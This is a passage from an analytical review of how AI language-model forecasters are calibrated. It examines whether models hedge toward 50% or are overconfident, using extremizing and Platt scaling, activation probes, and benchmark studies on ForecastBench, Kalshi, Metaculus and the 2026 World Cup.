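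Schwarz's remaining example is a plain case of overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that Argentina's official exchange rate would depreciate by at least 8% by the end of the year. Its rationale had seven sourced paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the possibility that the coming midterm election would reverse the trend. President Javier Milei's party won the election, the peso rose by about 10% the next day, and the depreciation by year-end was about 5%. All four forecasts would have scored better closer to 50%, so extremizing would have worsened their scores.

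The audit was also poorly suited to finding hedging, because the auditors examined only very bad forecasts and hedged forecasts usually score fairly well. The McCarthy forecast had a Brier score of 0.04, while the Security Council forecast had a score of 0.85. A benchmark could contain many 20% forecasts that should have been 2%, and almost none of them would appear among its worst results.

Selection also makes a retreat look more common than it is. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives each of a hundred events an 8% chance, about eight will happen. A careful agent will often have described in its rationale how each of those eight could come about, so an auditor who knows the outcome will find that it had "named the right pathway". Of the four cases, only the New York one has a number in the rationale that can be compared with the forecast. Schwarz calls the examples rare and says he couldn't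 be sure that the agents running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't do the same.

The same agent also erred in the opposite direction, setting aside its own evidence in favor of more confidence. In a case that FutureSearch describes elsewhere, the agent noted that a comprehensive package of measures in late September might have reduced the need for further action that year, but dismissed this because a pause of several months would contradict "established patterns".

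A fairer test would use every forecast in the benchmark, including the good ones. Readers who didn't know the outcomes could see each rationale without its final number and write down the probability they think it supports. If the agent's probabilities were consistently closer to 50% than the readers', that would be hedging. If they were consistently lower than the readers' on questions about whether something would change, whether the readers' were above or below 50%, that would be status-quo bias.

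### Comparing stated forecasts with internal activations

All of these cases rely on the model's written reasoning to show how it arrived at the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, published in July 2026 by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that it does. They removed news articles one at a time from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster, a pair of models trained for forecasting. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the smaller model's stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs.

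When they also forced the larger model to answer without any reasoning, its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned at length, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If Claude Opus 4.6 works similarly, which nobody has shown, the phrase "unstable across cycles" may be a justification for a low number that was already fixed.

Sarfati and colleagues therefore looked for a measure of confidence that didn't depend on the model's words. They asked a language model questions with short free-text answers, such as the name of a court or a stadium, and the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. Without changing the model, they then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe's input was the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text.

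On 3,020 responses from the smaller Eternis model, the stated probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe's probabilities. The stated probabilities erred toward overconfidence. They were nearly calibrated below 50%, but answers with a stated probability of about 75% were correct only 44% of the time, and those at about 93% were correct 70% of the time.

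The probe was also better calibrated on two general-purpose models. The error fell from 0.287 to 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence lies more in the model's stated probabilities than in its underlying knowledge. For the Eternis model, this slightly overstates the evidence. The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated probabilities had no such correction. Given one right and one wrong answer, both measures assigned higher confidence to the right one about 76% of the time, so the probe was no better at telling them apart. A formula fitted to the stated probabilities might therefore have done about as well as the probe.

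The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe identified the right answer 78% of the time and the stated probability only 69%. Excluding responses in which the model wrote a probability partway through its reasoning did not remove the probe's advantage, so the activations contained information that the stated probability lacked.

The probes measured the model's confidence in its own answer, which isn't quite the same as a forecast of a named event. To test for hedging directly, researchers could train a probe on yes-or-no questions to predict whether the event happens, then check it on new questions. If events with a probe reading of 3% happened about 3% of the time while the model's stated forecasts for them stayed at 20%, missing information couldn't explain the gap, because the model would already have contained the information needed for the lower forecast.

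## Pushing forecasts outward as a test and a remedy

Researchers can test a model for underconfidence without reading its reasoning. They extremize its forecasts by multiplying the log odds of each one by the same number above 1, which moves the forecasts away from 50%. They then check the scores on questions not used to choose the number. If the scores improve, the original forecasts were probably too moderate. Extremizing can also correct underconfidence, since a multiplier that worked on old questions may work on new ones.

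The results so far conflict. In 2025 a multiplier of √3, about 1.73, improved the forecasts of a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In 2026 a team from Bridgewater and MIT tried the same multiplier on another system, and the forecasts got worse.

### How far the forecasts move

With a multiplier d, the correction is:

log odds of the new forecast = d × log odds of the old forecast

This is the same as raising the odds to the power d. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising them to the power √3 gives 4.34 to 1, or 81%. A forecast of 90%, at 9 to 1, becomes 45 to 1, or 98%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change. Statisticians often fit the multiplier to past results, usually with an intercept that shifts all the forecasts up or down, and call the method Platt scaling.

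If events forecast at p happen with frequency f, pushing the forecast outward from p to q changes the average Brier score by (q − p)(q + p − 2f). For forecasts above 50%, the score improves when f is above the midpoint of p and q.

| Original forecast | After multiplying by √3 | Brier score improves if events happen more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% |
| 80% | 91.7% | 85.8% |
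| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| 97% | 99.8% | 98.4% |

A multiplier of √3 improves the Brier score only if the calibration slope is above roughly 1.3. A forecaster with a slope of 1.2 is underconfident, but √3 overcorrects enough to worsen the score. An improvement is therefore good evidence of underconfidence, but a worse score is only weak evidence against it. A multiplier of 1.1 would detect milder underconfidence, because it improves the score whenever the slope is above about 1.05.

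Moving forecasts from 97% to 99.8% improves the Brier score if fewer than 1.6% of the events fail to happen, but it improves the log score only if fewer than 1.1% fail to happen. The results below are all Brier scores.

Extremizing can also improve scores when a model leans toward Yes. If a model gives 30% to events that happen 15% of the time, extremizing by √3 lowers the forecast to 19% and improves the score, though the error may have come from the lean rather than from hedging. With the same lean, extremizing would make forecasts above 50% worse, so improvement on both sides of 50% is better evidence of underconfidence than improvement on one side.

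### Where √3 comes from

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe the Bridgewater system in *AIA Forecaster*. They credit the idea of extremizing to Baron and colleagues (2014) and the value √3 to Neyman and Roughgarden (2022). They preferred a published value because one fitted to their own questions might have worked only on those questions. The formula they cite is meant for a group of forecasters. It multiplies the average of the members' log odds by d to correct for the effect of averaging, not specifically for hedging.

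One argument they take from Baron and colleagues concerns random error. If forecasters make symmetric errors around the right answer, the median of their forecasts is unbiased but the mean is not. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and three forecasters miss by −1.5, 0 and +1.5 in log odds, giving forecasts of 67%, 90% and 98%. The median is 90%, but the mean is 85%, because there is more room below 90% than above it.

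Human forecasts on the Bridgewater team's questions fit this argument. Superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.1110, compared with 0.1123 for their mean. For members of the public, who presumably make larger errors, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159.

Multiplying log odds treats 50% as the forecast of someone who knows nothing, which often isn't right. In a race with five equally strong candidates, someone who knows only that should give each of them 20%. The √3 correction lowers each forecast to 8%, and the five then add up to 42%. The fixed √3 version has no intercept, but fitting one along with the multiplier can help, because the correction then pushes forecasts away from the usual frequency of such events instead of from 50%.

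### What the Bridgewater system gained

The Bridgewater system starts with ten runs of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Each run does its own searches and gives a probability. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the ten and searches for facts that might settle them. If the supervisor's confidence in its revised forecast is high, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds by √3.

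Alur and colleagues compared corrections on 498 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and data series such as share prices. Without a correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Correction | √3, fixed in advance | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to the Berkeley questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Average log odds, then multiply | 0.1085 | – | – |
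| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line fitted to the probabilities | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, they fitted the correction for each question using only the other questions, so no question influenced its own result. The isotonic figure is useful because isotonic regression can move forecasts in either direction. It improved the score here, whereas Halawi and colleagues found no gain from it with their GPT-4 system.

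The gain of 0.0064 from the √3 correction may come partly from the supervisor. The supervisor alone lowered the score to 0.1125, and the corrected score of 0.1076 matches the headline score of the complete system. If the corrected score includes the supervisor and the uncorrected one doesn't, the correction accounts for 0.0049 of the gain. The version that averages log odds can't use the supervisor and still reached 0.1085, so most of the gain seems to come from the correction.

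Platt scaling fitted to the questions released by Halawi and colleagues produced just over half the gain. Those questions all resolved by early 2024, so o3 may have learned some of the answers in training. That would make the questions a poor guide to how it forecasts events whose outcomes it doesn't know. But even a careful fit to old questions can be wrong for new ones if the best multiplier differs between question sets.

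The largest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This is partly because the √3 adjustment moves forecasts in those ranges by up to 12 percentage points, and forecasts near 50% or 100% by much less. But forecasts improved on both sides of 50%, which suggests that a lean toward Yes is not the whole explanation.

The Bridgewater system scored best with a multiplier of 2.27, but this is only a rough estimate of how underconfident the system was. A multiplier fitted to the benchmark beat √3 by only 0.0005, so a wide range of multipliers would have done about equally well.

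For the superforecasters' median forecasts, the best multiplier was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Superforecasters are human, so underconfidence of this size can arise without RLHF or safety training. There were eight forecasts per question on average, and combining them is one likely reason the median was too moderate. The system's higher multiplier of 2.27 could reflect some additional hedging by o3, but the difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence of it.

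The correction also changes whether the system or the superforecasters score better. The system's score was slightly worse than the superforecasters' without √3 (0.1125 against 0.1110) and slightly better with it, though the latter difference wasn't significant (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues acknowledge that correcting only one side is unfair. When they gave the superforecasters their own best multiplier, the system with √3 still had the better score.

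The test could exaggerate the gain because its questions all date from July 2024 and many ask whether some price or index will be higher on a later date. Such outcomes tend to move together. If markets rise over the period, many 60% forecasts come true at once and look underconfident.

The other problem is leakage. All the questions had resolved by the time of the test, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the search results gave away later information. Extremizing looks especially good when a model has seen the answer, because a confident forecast is then nearly always right. For example, if a leaked forecast of 80% is extremized by √3 to 92%, its score improves by 0.033. About one question in five would have to benefit this much to account for the entire gain. When Alur and colleagues removed all the responses that a screening model had flagged, the system's score before the correction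 barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

A small live test avoided leakage. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, the complete system scored 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111, but the difference is too small to be reliable with so few questions. With its searches switched off, the system scored 0.3609, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Only confident errors can produce a score that bad. If the √3 step was still on, as the description implies, it made those errors more confident, because a fixed multiplier is the same whether or not the forecaster has read any current news.

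### Hedging in the model's own words

Alur and colleagues believe that language models hedge toward 50%, probably because of RLHF, though they don't test that cause. They say that a model will often forecast 60% when the true probability is 85%. If so, multiplying the log odds by √3 is a weak remedy, since it raises 60% only to 67%. Reaching 85% takes a multiplier of about 4.3. They also found that simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce hedging.

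An appendix titled "LLMs Attenuate Forecasts" reproduces two pieces of o3's reasoning. One question, asked on 21 July 2024, was whether an index of US corporate bonds would be higher on 20 August, which it was. The reasoning includes the fact that the index had risen in about 61% of past months and starts from an estimate of 62%. It then lists risks, including thin summer trading and the Federal Reserve keeping interest rates high, and lowers the estimate to 60%.

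This is a poor example of hedging. The final forecast was one point below the historical frequency, and lowering it from 62% to 60% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score if 62% was right. The √3 correction would have raised the forecast to 67%, further from the historical frequency than any probability o3 wrote. Nothing in o3's reasoning supports 67%, although it would have scored better because the index rose.

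The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record on 20 August. Because the record had lasted 14 years, the model estimated that it had about a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week, and so a 99.4% chance of lasting the month. The model also wrote that swimmers tend to break records at major meets and that the Paris Olympics were about to start. It added a small risk of a mistaken Wikipedia update, since the question relied on Wikipedia. It then wrote that it would lower the forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

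This is an explicit description of hedging, but the Olympics were a good reason to go below 99.4%, and the last step was only one percentage point. Cielo kept the record. If 99.4% was the right forecast, answering 97% added about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Cautious remarks like this are easy to find, but they can't explain an average gain of 0.005 or more. That gain came mostly from forecasts in the 20s, 30s, 60s and 70s, where it's harder to tell what the evidence supported.

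### The same multiplier on GPT-5.1

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, wanted to stop language models from giving contradictory probabilities to related questions. As one of several simple comparisons, they multiplied the log odds of forecasts from a newer system, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search, by √3. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench rounds released between May and July 2026.

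Yuan and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference. Many of the questions were also the same question with different end dates, so there were fewer independent outcomes than 1,587. But even if the loss is real, it's compatible with both underconfidence and overconfidence, as two invented forecasters show:

| | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% on 44 questions, 95% on 56 |
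| Outcomes | Underconfident, with a slope of 1.2 | Overconfident: 92% of the 95% forecasts come true |
| Brier score before √3 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Brier score after √3 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

Both forecasters reproduce the published scores almost exactly. GPT-5.1 could hedge mildly, like C, in which case √3 is too strong, or its forecasts could already be too extreme, like D's. The fitted slope, or a plot of how often its 70% and 90% forecasts came true, would show which is the case.

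The result does rule out √3 as a safe default for every language model. The most obvious explanation for the difference from the Bridgewater result is that the newer model may hedge less than o3, but the number of runs could matter just as much. The Bridgewater team applied √3 to a combination of ten runs. Yuan and colleagues call their baseline an "ensemble mean" in one place, but its score is that of a single run. The mean of ten GPT-5.1 runs scored 0.1417.

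Averaging alone can change whether multiplying log odds by √3 improves or worsens a forecast. In the earlier example, two calibrated forecasters each saw a different clue and said 80% or 20%. Multiplying one forecaster's log odds by √3 worsens her score from 0.160 to 0.174, but doing the same to the log odds of their average forecast improves its score from 0.131 to 0.118.

Single runs are also noisy. Judging by the gain from averaging, a GPT-5.1 run was typically about 10 percentage points from the mean of its ten runs, compared with about 6.5 points for o3. A run that gives 90% when the others average 75% is probably too confident, even if the model tends to be cautious. Averaging removes much of this noise and usually raises the calibration slope. Yuan and colleagues have the ten runs, so they could apply √3 to the average. If that helped, the number of runs would be a better explanation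 than the newer model.

The instructions and the questions differed too. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. That alone should have made extremizing more useful, although a similar warning had almost no effect in the prompt experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues also blocked prediction-market websites, while the Bridgewater system's headline score on market questions matches that of the version that saw the market price. In 2026, market questions counted for half of the average, although they were only 243 of the 1,587 questions.

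### Pulling forecasts inward

If √3 made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse because the model was overconfident, pulling them toward 50% should have helped. Yuan and colleagues tried several forms of shrinkage, and some improved the score slightly, but none pulled forecasts toward 50%.

The main method used a set of related questions generated for each original question, including its negation, alternative outcomes, and broader or narrower versions. It moved each forecast toward the average of its set, which lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1503. A version that moved the noisier forecasts further reached 0.1492. Applying the main method to log odds instead of probabilities raised the score to 0.1552.

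The average of a set can be well below 50%, since most alternative outcomes are unlikely, so a 40% forecast might move outward to 30%. Another version shrank every forecast toward zero and scored 0.1498. That moves an 80% forecast inward but a 20% forecast outward, so the gain could come from correcting a lean toward Yes or overconfidence at the high end. Yuan and colleagues don't report a multiplier of 0.8, which would have been the direct opposite of extremizing.

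Any multiplier that pushes forecasts outward can also worsen inconsistencies between a question and its negation. A forecaster who gives consistent answers gets the same Brier score on a set of questions and on their negations, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the originals and 0.176 on the negations. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its negation, one of the two forecasts must be on the wrong side of 50%. Multiplying the log odds by √3 raises both to 67%, so their total goes from 120% to 134%. Over the whole set, the squared error of these totals, measured from 100%, rose by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076.

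### Two gains without a known direction

Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a forecasting bot on 177 resolved Metaculus questions. Platt scaling improved its Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the crowd. The bot beat the crowd only after this correction, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Its lead of 0.0018 per question totals 0.32 over the 177 questions, less than the 0.36 that a single wrong forecast at 60% would add.

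The result is also disputed. In September 2024 Danny Halawi, who had led the Berkeley study, reported informally that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. Critics also suspected that the bot's searches had returned articles from after the forecast date, partly because Google's publication dates are unreliable. If so, the correction may have helped partly because leaked answers had made some forecasts right.

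The other gain comes from Metaculus's own bot tournaments, where Metaculus applied Platt scaling to forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both improvements were highly significant. The gain on yes-or-no questions is two and a half times the gain Alur and colleagues reported, so it might look like strong evidence that the bots hedged.

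An improved score after fitted Platt scaling does not by itself show that a bot was hedging, because the scaling can move forecasts inward as well as outward. Suppose a bot's 80% forecasts come true 93% of the time. Correcting them to 93% improves its expected score by 0.017. If they come true only 67% of the time, correcting them to 67% improves the score by the same amount. The fitted slope would be about 1.9 for the first bot and 0.5 for the second. Metaculus's summary of the result gives the gain but not the slope. Some of the gain could also have come from a fitted intercept, which would correct a lean toward Yes or No.

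Neighboring tournaments don't settle the direction either. Bots in 2024 made fewer extreme forecasts than the professionals, which suggests a slope above 1, but capping was associated with better scores among the winners in autumn 2025, which suggests that some bots were too extreme. The field was also large and varied. According to *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions in the first quarter alone. If Metaculus fitted each bot separately, the average gain could come from both pushing hedging bots' forecasts outward and pulling overconfident bots' forecasts inward.

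### Correcting the number by reading the reasoning

Like binning, a multiplier changes every 70% forecast in the same way. Yuan and colleagues' main method can in principle distinguish a 70% forecast that should have been 95% from one that should have been 55%, because it uses the written reasoning as well as the number. They trained a smaller model, a version of Qwen, to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a set of related questions and give new probabilities. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375.

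When they removed the reasoning and left only the questions and numbers, the score was 0.1476. Using only the numbers, the smaller model could have learned to push every forecast outward or inward, so this limited gain suggests that GPT-5.1 had no large, uniform bias in either direction. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training also penalized the smaller model for moving far from the original forecasts. But the version with the reasoning had the same penalty and gained more than three times as much.

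Another version read ten GPT-5.1 runs on the same question, with no related questions, and scored 0.1382. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417, so reading the reasoning may have added something that averaging missed. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether the new probabilities were further from 50% than the originals. If they were, and were also better calibrated, GPT-5.1's reasoning would have supported bolder forecasts than it gave.

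## Whether newer reasoning models still hedge

Yuan and colleagues found that extremizing GPT-5.1's forecasts made the scores worse, but this could happen whether the model was hedging mildly or was overconfident. Studies that compare forecasts directly with how often the events happened should be more informative. Those published in 2025 and 2026 have conflicting results for the newer models, partly because they measured different things.

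### A mix-up over what the numbers meant

The August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that frontier models give probabilities that are too high on prediction-market questions, and that models that reason for longer are worse calibrated. Its only source for this is Nel (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 40% resolved Yes. Each model answered each question once, given its description but no news.

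The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's Brier score was 0.433, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always saying 50%. Its 104 most confident forecasts averaged 96%, but only 34% of those events happened. Yet GPT-5.2 picked the right answer on 65% of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with such a bad Brier score.

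The explanation is in the prompt. Nel asked each model to answer yes or no, and then to give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that puts an event at 5% should therefore answer "no" and 5. But Nel ended the prompt by telling the models that if they were 70% confident, they should be correct about 70% of the time. That sentence suggests that the number should be the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, in which case the same model would answer "no" and 95.

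GPT-5.2 evidently took the second reading, since it answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50. Nel scored every number as the probability of Yes, so an answer of "no" with 95 counted as a 95% forecast that the event would happen. If the event didn't happen, the model got a Brier score of 0.90 instead of the 0.0025 it would have gotten under the second reading.

Nel's totals confirm the mix-up. For each range of confidence, the study gives GPT-5.2's "accuracy" and its number of forecasts. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives 121, the number of questions that resolved Yes, not the 196 that GPT-5.2 answered correctly. On the second reading, GPT-5.2's Brier score, estimated from Nel's published averages, would be about 0.25, roughly the same as the 0.24 for always forecasting 40%.

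Three of the other models mixed the two readings, as the first two columns show.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Answers correct | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
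| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 82% | 66% | 32% |

The last three columns largely avoid this problem because they treat forecasts of 5 and 95 as equally confident. They still show overconfidence in all five models, but much less than the headline figures do. GPT-5.2's confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 15 points, rather than 40 or 60.

A forecaster's confidence in a chosen answer gives less information than a probability of Yes. A consistent forecaster is always at least 50% confident in her answer, because otherwise she would choose the other one, so forecasts of 10% and 90% both count as 90% confidence. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of 90% and 10% forecasts, and the 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time while the 10% forecasts never do. Its chosen answers are right 90% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated, although it overestimates the probability of Yes by 10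 percentage points in both groups.

### What remains of the overconfidence

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly gave the kind of number Nel wanted, so its forecasts can be checked at both extremes. Forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, but 7 of the 36 events happened, when fewer than two would be expected if the forecasts were calibrated. Forecasts above 90% averaged 95%, but only 14 of the 20 events happened. A rough fit to Nel's grouped data gives a calibration slope of about 0.5 (95% interval 0.3 to 0.65), which indicates substantial overconfidence.

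This result is more reliable for low forecasts than for high ones. At least 14 of Opus 4.5's "no" answers came with a number of 50 or more. If a few of those numbers were its confidence in "no" (as in "95% sure of No") rather than the probability of the event, its high forecasts would look worse than they were. This error can't explain the seven events that happened after the model had rated them unlikely.

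None of the five models avoided extreme numbers the way the Berkeley system did. The share of forecasts within about 10 points of 0% or 100% was 16% for DeepSeek, 19% for Opus 4.5 and between 34% and 38% for the other three. This comparison doesn't depend on which interpretation a model used, since 5% and 95% are equally far from 50%.

But Nel's models had no news, so the study can't test for hedging on nearly settled questions, which is what Halawi and colleagues described.

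The claim about longer reasoning has weaker support. It rests on a comparison of models from different companies, which differ in size, training data and much else, and Nel told all five to write out their reasoning before answering. The three that Nel describes as having extended or enhanced reasoning (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2) have the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, but with only five models, that could easily be a coincidence. Once the mix-up is removed, Qwen3 replaces GPT-5.2 as the worst, with a slightly larger gap.

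Nel suggests that a long chain of reasoning may build up support for the model's first guess. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* presents it as the established cause. To test it, researchers would have to run one model on the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort. The closest results described earlier don't clearly support it. The larger Eternis model was about as confident without reasoning as with it, and step-by-step prompts made forecasts more extreme without making them less accurate.

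### Models with news in the prompt

The study of 464 Metaculus questions mentioned earlier, now titled *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), gave each model short summaries of 30 news articles per question, which provided some basis for confidence. The 12 models included o3, o3-pro, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions dated from July to December 2024 and resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. Lu asked each model for a range and then a single probability, did this five times, and combined the answers.

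The models were typically overconfident about events to which they gave high probabilities, and fairly well calibrated on events they put below 10%. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened half the time. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, above which its forecasts were much too high. The two o3 models were better calibrated here than under a second prompt that Lu tried.

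Overconfidence combined with a lean toward Yes could explain why the errors are concentrated at the high end. Overconfidence alone should also make low forecasts too low, but a lean toward Yes makes them too high, so the two errors can cancel below 50% and add up above it. For example, if a model has a calibration slope of 0.7 and an intercept of −0.7, events it puts at 10% happen 10% of the time, those it puts at 50% happen 33% of the time, and those it puts at 90% happen 70% of the time. This is close to the pattern Lu describes. Good calibration below 10% therefore doesn't show that a model is free of these errors.

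Combining five answers usually makes forecasts more moderate. The single answers were therefore probably at least as overconfident as the combined ones.

In a second prompt, Lu asked the model to write a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. With the same news articles, both Claude models made the opposite error and became underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The newer model's Brier score worsened from 0.181 to 0.235.

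Some of this may come from combining five scripts with different endings. If the event happens in three scripts and not in the other two, their average will be moderate even though each script is definite. But the result still suggests that hedging is not a fixed trait of a model, because the Claude models were underconfident with one prompt and, like most of the other models, tended toward overconfidence with the other.

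Lu's comparison with human experts shows why an average score reveals little about hedging. Lu puts the experts far ahead of o3, but compares their median score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's mean score, 0.135. The experts' mean was 0.157, on 157 of the 334 questions in Lu's main set. Their median and mean together suggest bold forecasting. Their forecasts were within 15 percentage points of the outcome on half of the questions, and large misses on some of the others pulled up the mean. A model could have a better mean than the experts and still hedge on the questions they found easy.

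Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) judge calibration more favorably in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. They evaluated current models on more than 1,300 resolved events from Prophet Arena, their benchmark of live prediction-market questions. They list calibrated uncertainty as an emerging strength, while the persistent weaknesses they identify include combining information and forecasting events that are close to resolution.

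That second weakness resembles what Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-4, whose forecasts were also fairly well calibrated overall. In both cases, the weakness could come from hedging or missed evidence.

### When the models can see the odds

Prediction markets are fairly accurate, so a model that can see the market price can score well by staying close to it. Bastani and colleagues found that several models on ForecastBench did this. When the prompt included the market's forecast, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. The typical difference was half a percentage point, and on 26 of 122 questions the numbers were identical.

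A model that copies the market price will be as well calibrated as the market, regardless of what it would have forecast by itself. If traders keep prices too close to 50%, the copied forecasts will look as if the model hedged.

Copying a price can also look like hedging because the price may be out of date. The prices in ForecastBench's prompts were typically about 10 days old by the time forecasts were due. News tends to push prices toward 0% or 100% as an event approaches, so an old price is often more moderate than the current one. A model that copies the old price can therefore seem to hedge when compared with the current crowd forecast. It may not seem to hedge on a reliability diagram, because an old price can be calibrated for what was known at the time.

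ForecastBench's rankings measure only accuracy. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reproduces a leaderboard from 20 April 2026 on which superforecasters were still first, with an index of 70.9. The best automated system scored 67.9, and Gemini 3 Pro, given the crowd's forecast, scored 67.8. The index is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always forecasting 50%. Scores of 70.9 and 67.9 correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.085 and 0.103.

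Hedging could account for some of that 0.018 gap but probably not all of it, since even dividing every log odds by √3 worsens the score by no more than about 0.014. The newer systems' progress doesn't show that they hedge less, because a model can improve its score by finding better information or copying better prices while hedging as much as before.

The clearest finding of underconfidence among 2026 studies comes from football. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four chat assistants with web search (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok) forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before kick-off. Each assistant gave one set of probabilities per match for a win by either team or a draw.

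All four were underconfident about the outcome they considered most likely, which happened more often than they predicted. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. The betting odds were underconfident too, so an assistant that copied them exactly would also have looked underconfident. Favorites that the odds put at about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. The odds were accurate only for the heaviest favorites, at about 81%.

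The assistants probably relied heavily on the odds. Claude cited them in every forecast and GPT-5.5 in 92%, though Gemini cited them in only 12%. Each assistant's probabilities for the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 or higher with the market's. Correlation alone can't rule out hedging, because forecasts halfway between the odds and one third would still correlate perfectly with the odds.

The scores are better evidence. Favorites did better than expected in this tournament, so extra hedging should have worsened a forecaster's score. The market's Brier score was 0.469 (on a scale from 0 to 2), and the four assistants did slightly worse, scoring between 0.471 and 0.483. The assistants, particularly Gemini, could have hedged a little more than the market, but not much more.

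The four findings are also not independent, because the assistants chose the same outcome in 92% of the matches. A World Cup with more upsets could have made all four look calibrated or overconfident. Hardly any football match is 98% certain the day before, so the matches offered few chances to hedge in the face of decisive evidence.

### The newest models

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested models from the autumn of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but not Google's Gemini 4. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 yes-or-no questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The models could search an archive of older pages and a filtered version of the live web. A reviewing model withheld pages with information from after the forecast date, and the filter blocked prediction-market sites.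 Each model forecast each question once per setting, so averaging couldn't affect the results.

Wang and colleagues avoided several of the problems above by asking for the probability of Yes, giving the models access to news, and withholding the market's price. They also ran every question without search, which shows how evidence changes a model's forecasts.

Their calibration measure, however, is the expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't distinguish hedging from overconfidence. Some of the measured error is also noise, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance on 287 questions. To tell whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 hedges, we would need a calibration slope, or how often events happened when the model gave them a probability near 0% or near 100%.

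The accuracy results don't show whether the models hedge. Five of the eight general models had Brier scores of about 0.18. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading models scored about the same as the market, and the best three scored slightly better. But a model that hedges on some questions can still match the market's score by doing better on others.

A moderate forecast from Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would be hard to interpret. It was the most accurate model without search, with a Brier score of about 0.20. When it could search, it read less than one page per question, and its score improved only to about 0.18. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most pages and improved the most. If Opus 5.5 gave 20% to an event that deserved 2%, it might be hedging, or it might not have opened the article with the decisive evidence.

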